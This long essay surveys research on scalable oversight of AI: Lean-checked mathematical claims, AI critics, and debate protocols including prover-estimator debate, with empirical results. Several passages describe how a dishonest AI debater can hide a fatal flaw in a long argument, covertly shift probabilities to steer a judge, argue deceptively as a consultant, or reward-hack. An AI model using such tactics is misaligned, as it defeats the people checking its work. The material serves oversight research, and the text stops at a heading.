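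*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic's release as a 70-page paper, with Claude as its only author, and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. No human mathematician had checked the proof at that point. OpenAI's version has 440,000 lines, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). If a line has about ten words, an average adult would need 51 hours to read Anthropic's Lean files and 308 hours to read OpenAI's, without stopping to understand anything. Reviewers don't need to do this reading because Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

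### What people still have to read

Someone still has to read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. As 凤凰网 points out, Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one in the paper, or whether someone has left out a condition or changed a definition. Such mistakes are easy to make. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A person who forgets this can write a theorem that looks right but means something else, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of it.

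The short statement VP ≠ VNP leaves out details that a reviewer needs. In some number systems 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. Aaronson therefore notes that the results about the permanent exclude those systems. Anthropic's paper is nevertheless titled "VP ≠ VNP over every field", and 凤凰网 explains that the exceptional case requires a different polynomial. Anyone comparing the paper with the Lean file has to notice which polynomial each part of the theorem is about.

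The Lean proof may also cover only some of a paper's claims. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but a reader has to know which results Lean has checked.

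Checking formal statements also takes time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results on October 6. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results in *On mass-produced math*, of which 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, though repairs are normal in research mathematics. If a specialist needed an hour to compare each of the roughly 156 formal statements with the original problem, the job would take about four working weeks. That is much less time than reading the proofs would take, but review capacity is still limited.

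Mathematicians can also remain unsure why a theorem is true, even when its statement is correct and its proof has been checked. They learn methods for the next problem from proofs, which is partly why STOC requires a human author to explain each paper on video. The papers that accompany the Lean files help, but the history of the search is mostly missing. According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the October results came with a summary of what the model had tried.

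Few things that people review have a formal statement to check against. A client can't write down in Lean what would make a consulting report good, and a program's tests usually cover only part of what its users need. The models that Wen and colleagues trained, for example, learned to write programs that passed easy tests but failed harder ones.

### Critics that point to suspected errors

When no kernel can verify the work, an AI system can point out suspected errors and let a person decide whether they are real. This can save a lot of time if errors are slow to find but quick to confirm.

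In an early OpenAI study of such critics, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries of texts. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than the contractors paid to review the code, but it also invented some. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the human reviewers helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

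Critics still differ greatly in how often they raise false alarms. Carnegie Mellon University tested its own Paper Reviewer and two other public tools on 78 papers and measured each tool's precision, the share of its criticisms that are sound.

| Tool | Criticisms per paper | Precision | Sound criticisms per paper | Unsound criticisms per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
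| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. The least precise tool produces the largest number of sound criticisms, so a reviewer with plenty of time might prefer it. But if each criticism takes ten minutes to assess, a paper takes about three hours with OpenAIReview and 47 minutes with CMU's tool. A hurried reviewer who assesses only the first five criticisms would probably get more from the precise tool. CMU's page also reports a smaller gap between AI and human reviewers than King and Worthington found. Reviews by GPT-5.2, an older model, matched or beat those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

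A critic can also make the reviewer less careful about everything it doesn't mention. Software teams already use AI critics on pull requests, but much of the evidence on how well this works comes from surveys.

### Human and AI judges of the same debates

If machines do most of the checking, they will also have to judge arguments from more capable systems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people and weaker models as judges of such arguments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate had at most 600 words and took about two and a half minutes to read.

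The 507 human participants were not experts in the topics and fell into five groups. In the main debate group, each person chose a statement, read one debate about it and chose again. In the consultancy group, people questioned a single model instead. Other groups answered a related question after the debate, or discussed the debate with other people or with AI models. About half of each group began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

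Accuracy in the main debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The AI judges had mixed results. These are the figures for people and for models that had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
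| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human oversight and that developers shouldn't assume it works as well with AI judges.

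The table is weak evidence that people are better judges, though. Every model except Gemma was right far more often than people, both before and after the debate, probably because the facts were in those models' training data. That left less room for improvement. Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by instructing models to hold true or false beliefs about a topic. Under those instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, about as high as people got, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed near 50%. But a model told to hold a false belief may keep it after the debate just because it is following instructions.

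The human result is also uncertain. In the debate group, 38 of 92 people answered correctly at first and 53 did afterwards, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The debate group finished about nine percentage points ahead of the consultancy group, but the margin of error for groups of this size is around 15 points. The debate group also started well below 50%, so some improvement was likely even if people had just guessed again.

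The 100-word limit kept participants attentive, but it also prevented the experiment from testing how either kind of judge copes with a long argument. The questions were about isolated facts, with no chain of reasoning in which an error could go unnoticed. A machine checker's main advantage is that it can read everything, which hardly mattered in this experiment.

Adding more machine checkers helps much less when they share blind spots. If a checker misses 10% of errors and three checkers make their mistakes independently, only 0.1% of errors will get past all three. If the three are copies with the same blind spots, close to 10% still will. In their experiment, Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than panels of three. When the copies discussed a debate, those in a correct minority gave up their view more often than those in a wrong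 minority corrected theirs.

Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges drawn from several models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% on panels of identical copies. They had also given the judges on the mixed panels different demographic personas, so they can't tell whether the variety of models or of personas explains the difference.

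## Whether a flaw in a long argument can always be pointed out briefly

Debate and machine checking both save a reviewer time by having a machine find the step that needs attention. This fails for an obfuscated argument, because no machine can find that step with a feasible amount of computation. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to this problem as one of four things debate would need before it could provide the right training rewards for a superintelligent system.

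### Debates about physics

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe people debating physics questions, such as one about icebergs and another about a ball on a string, in front of judges who knew less physics. They had already changed the rules to stop several tricks. Debaters had to commit to explicit claims so that they couldn't dodge questions, and cross-examination kept them from changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement later. But a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

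In this method, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend each of these points in the same way. After many repetitions, they either are defending something true or have collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

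Barnes and Christiano thought a dishonest debater could make a long argument with hard-to-find errors for every physics question they were studying. The evidence is thin because they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. They were less sure that the tactic helps in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater already has many other ways to confuse a judge.

An honest debater can be sure that such an argument is wrong without knowing which step fails, because the reason for rejecting its conclusion may have nothing to do with its steps. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it is prime because, apart from 1 and itself, it has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must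 be false. But anyone who could always tell which one could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range, and no publicly known method can do that.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool a judge, because the judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign.

### One false step in a thousand

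A debater can use simple logic to build an argument with about a thousand steps and exactly one error. The debater replaces a false claim X with two claims, "if B, then X" and "if the previous claim is true, then X", where B is a claim whose truth neither debater can determine. Together the two claims imply X. In formal logic an if-then claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Splitting every claim this way for ten rounds, with a new B each time, produces 1,024 claims, one of them false. Barnes and Christiano give a version of this example.

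Suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,000 steps, all of which must be true. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but neither of them knows which step is wrong. Settling a step takes so much work that Bob can't check them all. If he could, he would name the false one, and cross-examination would work. The judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the argument contains one false step, and can have some randomly chosen steps settled. The table shows what the judge learns if all the chosen steps turn out to be true.

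| Steps checked | Chance of hitting the false step | Probability of a false step if all checks pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 49.97% |
| 10 | 1% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 47.4% |
| 500 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 950 | 95% | 4.8% |

A judge learns almost nothing from checking one step or even ten. At five minutes a step, checking ten steps takes 50 minutes, while checking 950 takes about 79 hours.

The table also assumes that the judge never misjudges a step. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, ten checks of a flawless argument will include at least one failed check about 9.6% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the argument with a false step. A failure would then raise the probability that the argument contains a false step only from 50% to about 52%. Barnes and Christiano found the same problem with honest arguments about physics. The debaters often assigned such similar probabilities to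 a single step that the judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest one.

Changing the rule for deciding the winner doesn't help. If Bob has to name a false step, he can only guess, and Alice wins 999 times out of 1,000. If the judge instead rejects any long argument that Bob says contains an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob can defeat every honest argument of this length by making the same claim. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument isn't too large or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

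### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed giving Bob an easier job. He no longer has to name the false step, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice then has to show where his probabilities are wrong, so if neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins. The current rules, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, work as follows:

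1. Alice answers a question with yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no at random with that probability and gives Alice a small opening reward if the result matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into q parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts. The protocol draws one combination and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case.
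4. Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and pays a penalty if they are inconsistent in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one part as the next claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and this judgement replaces Bob's probabilities in the final payoff.

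Alice's payoff at each level is:

r^k × c × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the drawn combination (or, at the end, the person) makes the claim true and 0 if not. The value of c is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The number of levels left is k, and r is a fraction below 1, so later rounds count for more. The opening reward is r^(d+1). Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

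Alice could split the argument with 1,000 steps into ten parts at each of three levels. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that one of the first ten parts must be false, but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. He gives each part 99% at the next level and 99.9% at the last. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice earns nothing on average before the end. She can then say that 99.9% is too low, but she would gain 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and lose 0.999 in the remaining one. That averages to zero, so Bob doesn't need to find the flaw to keep her from profiting.

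### Stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same probabilities against an honest argument whose 1,000 steps are all true. Alice then earns only 0.001 at the end, because Bob has divided one large lie into many small ones. The protocol guarantees an honest Alice more than this only if her argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in the parts can't add up to a much larger error in the whole. More exactly, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, even if the errors are correlated. The protocol sets r = 1/ρ.

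Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and Alice relies on the majority. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 studies find that the drug works, a single error overturns the majority, and ρ is 50. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be true has a ρ of 10.

With ρ set to 4 and three levels, an honest Alice with a stable argument is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/4^4, or about 0.004. She earns only a quarter of that, 0.001, with the 1,000-step argument. Setting ρ to 10 would admit the argument, but the guaranteed reward would fall to 0.0001, and training would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal. Checking single steps at random would work about as well.

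### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice's argument is honest and ρ-stable, and she knows the right answer to every part that might come up, she averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1), even if Bob has unlimited computing power.

The protocol's guarantee against dishonest arguments doesn't require stability. For any strategy Alice settles on, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to her share of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η. An Alice who is right on 60% of questions can therefore earn little more than 60% of what an honest Alice is guaranteed. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol may reject them, so it gives up some correct answers for safety.

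Together, these results apply to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. In any such equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided each of the two assumptions fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), guaranteeing 95% correct answers requires each assumption to fail on at most one in 25,600 questions.

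Bob is supposed to need roughly as much computation as Alice. The theorem limits the size of his circuit to about q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question and each gate may consult Alice. This limit grows fairly slowly with n if q is fixed, but the constants are enormous. With ten parts per level and the 95% guarantee above, it is about 6 × 10^19 × n. This is an upper limit, and a trained model might need far less.

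The proof also doesn't give developers a way to find this Bob. It constructs him by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which developers don't have, so they would have to hope that ordinary training produces a similar Bob.

An earlier version of the theorem had an error because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and fixed it by using the overall probability that each part is wrong instead.

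In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't substantially change people's views about obfuscated arguments. She said the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, because proofs and other arguments that need every step to be true aren't stable. Irving agreed and added that Bob must be about as capable as Alice and have access to what she knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to hide flaws that Bob can't assign sensible probabilities to.

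Barnes also allowed that obfuscation might be rare in practice. The honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, such as relying too little on independent lines of evidence.

### A simpler protocol and a limit on all protocols

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), by Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who corrected the theorem, replaces Bob's probabilities with random choices. The debaters agree beforehand on how answers to the parts combine, for example by majority. Alice breaks her claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in those answers, using a quantity from complexity theory that equals ρ. If the sensitivity is above the agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, favoring the parts that matter most, and Alice must defend it the same way. After d levels, a person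 judges the remaining claim.

In the drug example, Bob would pick one of the 66 favourable studies. If Alice is lying about the majority, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so he has at least a 26% chance of picking a false one even without knowing which are false.

If Alice's original answer is wrong, each run has a probability of at least 1/ρ^d of exposing it, whatever she does. With three levels of 99 parts each, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but if ρ is 4, that probability is at least 1 in 64. Over 191 runs, the probability of exposing the wrong answer is over 95%.

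This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. It holds for every question, rather than on average over many. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning each debater does best by following the protocol honestly whatever the other does. Bob no longer has to work out a special reply to Alice's strategy, which should make training easier. But an honest Alice still has to find a stable argument and know the answers to all its parts.

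The guarantee also depends on an accurate judge. If a human judge wrongly rejects a true claim in 1% of runs, an honest Alice would fail at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time. The judge could allow a few failures, but would then need more runs to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. If every level of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, Bob and the judge together must settle at least 0.9 × ρ^d of those questions to reach the right verdict at least 95% of the time. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole breakdown of the argument. For the argument with 1,000 steps, they would have to settle at least 900. Cross-examination needs one human check only because Bob has already done the others.

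The limit depends on modelling human judgement as an oracle, as earlier theoretical work on debate does. Complexity theorists know much stronger protocols for computations whose code the checker can read, but nobody has such code for human judgement. The paper leaves open whether a weaker assumption would help, and whether Bob could exploit limits on Alice's computing power.

### Correct verdicts that still mislead

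Even if Bob can find every false step, Alice may have several ways to win honestly, and her choice among them can influence the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can choose evidence that proves it is unsafe and also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

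The analysis covers the 2023 version of cross-examination with stated probabilities. These probabilities come from samples, so the judge has to tolerate small errors, and Alice can shift every probability slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact she wants to convey. If the shift is smaller than 1/(16D), where D sets the precision of the judge's check, her chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. The transcript's information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the transcript reveals a fixed share of the fact.

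These results assume that Bob is honest and takes enough samples. The result about information also assumes that every step has a true probability between 1% and 99%, and that the judge starts out uncertain about the hidden fact. The effect can be slow. D is at least 150, so the largest shift covered by the guarantee is 1/2,400. With a shift that small, the square of the shift times the number of steps reaches 1 only after 5.76 million steps. But the analysis covers only small changes to probabilities. A debater who chooses which evidence to present, as in the bridge example, might influence a judge much faster.

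Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob also challenge the average error over the last W steps. This detects a steady shift of 1/(D√W) or more, so a window of 256 steps would catch a shift of 1/(16D). Under this rule, an Alice who shifts her probabilities that much wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time. However, the judge has more to check, and smaller shifts still go undetected.

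### Evidence that would settle the question

The theory doesn't establish whether people can make stable arguments for the decisions they care about. A conclusion supported by many independent studies looks promising, but a contract is harder because one misplaced clause can ruin it. Even a conclusion that a large majority of studies support may be fragile if most of them used the same faulty dataset. Researchers could break finished legal reviews, scientific reports and software changes into parts and measure how many errors it would take to reverse each conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might use Lean proofs for mathematical claims and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

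Experiments with AI models have barely addressed the problem. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without clear improvement, and the provers often broke claims into parts that were barely relevant to them. Guan and Hou attribute the failures to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn. They say scale wasn't the only cause, but their experiment can't establish this because they tested only small models. They acknowledge that the result doesn't refute the theory and that they didn't build a test with hidden flaws.

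Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* had better results on mathematics problems with known answers. When a single model was trained on an AI judge's verdicts, its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. The paper didn't test cases where neither debater can find the flaw.

A direct test would use two strong, evenly matched models and arguments whose conclusions both models could recognise as false but whose errors neither could locate. For number problems, the experimenters could multiply two large primes and keep the factors secret, so only they would know which step was false. For physics, they could use questions that a laboratory measurement has settled. They would also need honest arguments of the same length, to see how often the protocol rejects them.

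Irving wrote in 2025 that earlier experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. If honest debaters still lost to arguments with hidden flaws under those conditions, better training alone would be unlikely to solve the problem. If they usually won by finding stable arguments, the 1,000-step example would matter much less.

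## Whether extra drafting effort favours the true answer

Obfuscated arguments are an extreme case. In most disputes both sides have evidence, and extra drafting helps each present it more persuasively. Advocates of debate expect the side with the true answer to gain more, because it has better evidence to present. Pessimists expect the other side to gain more, because it can make any claim the judge cannot check.

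A variation on the earlier selection model shows what this depends on. Each side writes some drafts and shows the judge its most persuasive one, and the judge picks the more persuasive of the two arguments. Persuasiveness follows a normal distribution. For the true side it has a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0.5 higher than the false side's. With these assumed values, the judge picks the true answer this often:

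| Drafts by the true side | Drafts by the false side | If both sides' drafts vary equally | If the false side's drafts vary 1.5 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 64% | 61% |
| 16 | 16 | 75% | 35% |
| 16 | 1 | 98% | 92% |
| 1 | 16 | 13% | 4% |

If both sides' drafts vary equally in quality, extra drafting favours the true answer, even though both sides improve equally. Each side presents something close to its best, so luck matters less and the true side's small lead decides more debates. If the false side's drafts vary more, extra drafting hurts the true answer, because the false side's best of 16 drafts usually beats the true side's best of 16. Giving one side far more drafts than the other has a larger effect than either of these effects.

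### Debates about stories

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this on HARD questions from QuALITY. They used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and kept only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. Two copies of a model read the story, then one argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the arguments, but not the story. Software marked quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

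Each debate had three rounds, and each side could write at most 150 words per round, so the judge read at most 900 words. (A consultant, who argued alone, could write 300 words per round.) Reading 900 words takes about three and a half minutes at the average reading speed for fiction. With best-of-16 sampling, the debaters could write up to 14,400 words to produce those 900. They could therefore draft more without giving the judge more to read.

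Khan and colleagues used two methods to make debaters more persuasive. In best-of-n sampling, the debater wrote several drafts and GPT-4-Turbo scored them to pick the best. In critique-and-refinement, a separate model wrote several critiques of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful, and the debater revised the draft. Best-of-n sampling worked better, though GPT-4-Turbo's own arguments stopped improving after 16 drafts.

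They then ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of drafting, and gave each an Elo rating, on which a 200-point lead means an expected win rate of about 76%. Debaters earned higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When copies of the same debater argued against each other on new questions, AI judges were more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. The choice of model affected ratings most, but accuracy also rose with rating among debaters that differed only in their number of drafts.

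In consultancy, by contrast, more drafts made the AI judge less accurate. Consultants became more persuasive, but those arguing for wrong answers gained the most. Khan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models had already been trained with RLHF, so they argued well for correct answers from the start but badly for incorrect ones. Consultants arguing for incorrect answers therefore had more room to improve, and extra drafts let them explore deceptive approaches.

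The AI judge was also easy to persuade. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher who worked on a follow-up experiment says that the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half of the time, so the judge could be right on at most about 60% of questions, even if every answer it rejected was wrong. Part of the decline may reflect how this particular judge behaves when nobody argues the other side.

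Khan and colleagues also found that the false side's drafts varied more in how convincing GPT-4-Turbo rated them. Under the model above, this should have favoured the false side, yet accuracy rose. Their explanation is that the false side had a variety of poor arguments available, which best-of-n sampling discarded. A wide range helps a debater only if it includes unusually good drafts, and most of the extra variety here was apparently among the weak ones.

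### Human judges of the same debates

For the main test with people, 21 judges made 953 judgements about 47 questions. Every debater and consultant was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The debates brought people's accuracy close to 89%, the score that annotators with access to the text had achieved on HARD questions in general. People were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a transcript and when they could question the AI systems. Asking questions didn't make them more accurate.

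These results come from a single level of drafting, so they can't show whether people judge better as machine effort rises. Khan and colleagues measured that trend only with AI judges. In their preliminary rounds and main test, people who read debates between GPT-4 models were right 86% to 92% of the time. The first round used single drafts and the last used best-of-16, so extra drafting had no obvious effect on people's accuracy. This is only a hint, because the questions, prompts, word limits and versions of GPT-4 also changed from round to round.

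In a separate round with 32 questions, human judges were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 than in any of the GPT-4 rounds. This fits the claim that better debaters help the judge, but it is weak evidence about the effect of drafting, because GPT-3.5 also used best-of-16 sampling.

The judges' mistakes show why an opponent helped. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who hears no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is withholding it. An opponent who has read the story can supply that evidence, but in 67% of the misjudged debates, the side arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked evidence.

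AI judges did worse when debaters could only write arguments, and much better when debaters could only provide verified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without quotations a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Their result therefore applies to disputes in which the judge can trust at least some of the evidence.

### When the judge can see everything

Many reviewers already have all the relevant material but lack the time or skill to use it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks closer to that situation. It used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, whose subjects included mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge saw everything. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were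 the same model and up to three weaker ones.

Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy in every type of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant can be assigned a wrong answer to defend. Debate also passed a harder test: when the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Each judge was still most accurate when it could read the article itself.

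Debate helped much less when nothing was hidden from the judge. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro's difference wasn't statistically significant, and the weakest judge did better without the debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, was also more accurate on the text-only tasks when it answered alone.

Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters by how often they persuaded a judge. All five were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with skill. On tasks with a hidden article it seemed to grow slightly, and on the other text tasks there was no clear trend. Showing the best of four drafts raised a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. (Four drafts are a weak test. The best of four is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the best of 16.)

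They also examined cases in which the machine argued for the answer it had chosen itself. That answer was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When the machine argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. That trade may be worthwhile if developers train on the verdicts, because consultancy would reinforce whatever mistakes the model already makes.

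### Training debaters to win

Training can change arguments more than choosing among finished drafts does. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to debate QuALITY questions against copies of itself. A debater's reward was the judge's expected confidence in its answer, so training didn't require labels showing which answers were correct.

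They first tried to make the judge less trusting, because the standard GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time in their set-up, even before the consultants were trained. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from experiments by Khan's group and by Michael and colleagues, which made it more accurate and its confidence more realistic.

The difference between debate and consultancy remained when the judge was more sceptical. Debate training raised this judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training models as consultants made them more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

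The reason for that difference is less clear. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants, each arguing for a different answer without seeing the other's case. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, which suggests judges benefited mainly from seeing a case for each answer, and less from the rebuttals. But unlike in debate, accuracy in this version didn't improve as the consultants became more skilled.

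### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on problems the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy said whether it agreed and argued its case. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

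They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right solutions and another for wrong ones. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's labels of that kind that are correct) and recall (the share of such solutions that the judge identifies). A judge therefore can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how macro-F1 changed when a critic joined a lone proposer.

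| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the third gain shrank to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

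Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge became less careful after a critic had commented. In the samples of correct verdicts they reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because they tested only five pairings, they treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

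Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening positions gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Two independent consultants used roughly as much compute as the debate but didn't match its results on code. Machine effort helped when it went into one competent check and further argument didn't, so the useful part of the protocol takes little compute.

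The critic did not have to oppose the proposer, so neither side had to defend a falsehood. A reader commenting on the project's online summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, objects that the protocol sounds more like a scaffolded grader than an adversarial debate, and the researchers agree that it isn't adversarial. The results support giving the judge a second opinion, but they don't show what happens when both sides work hard to win.

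### Unequal effort

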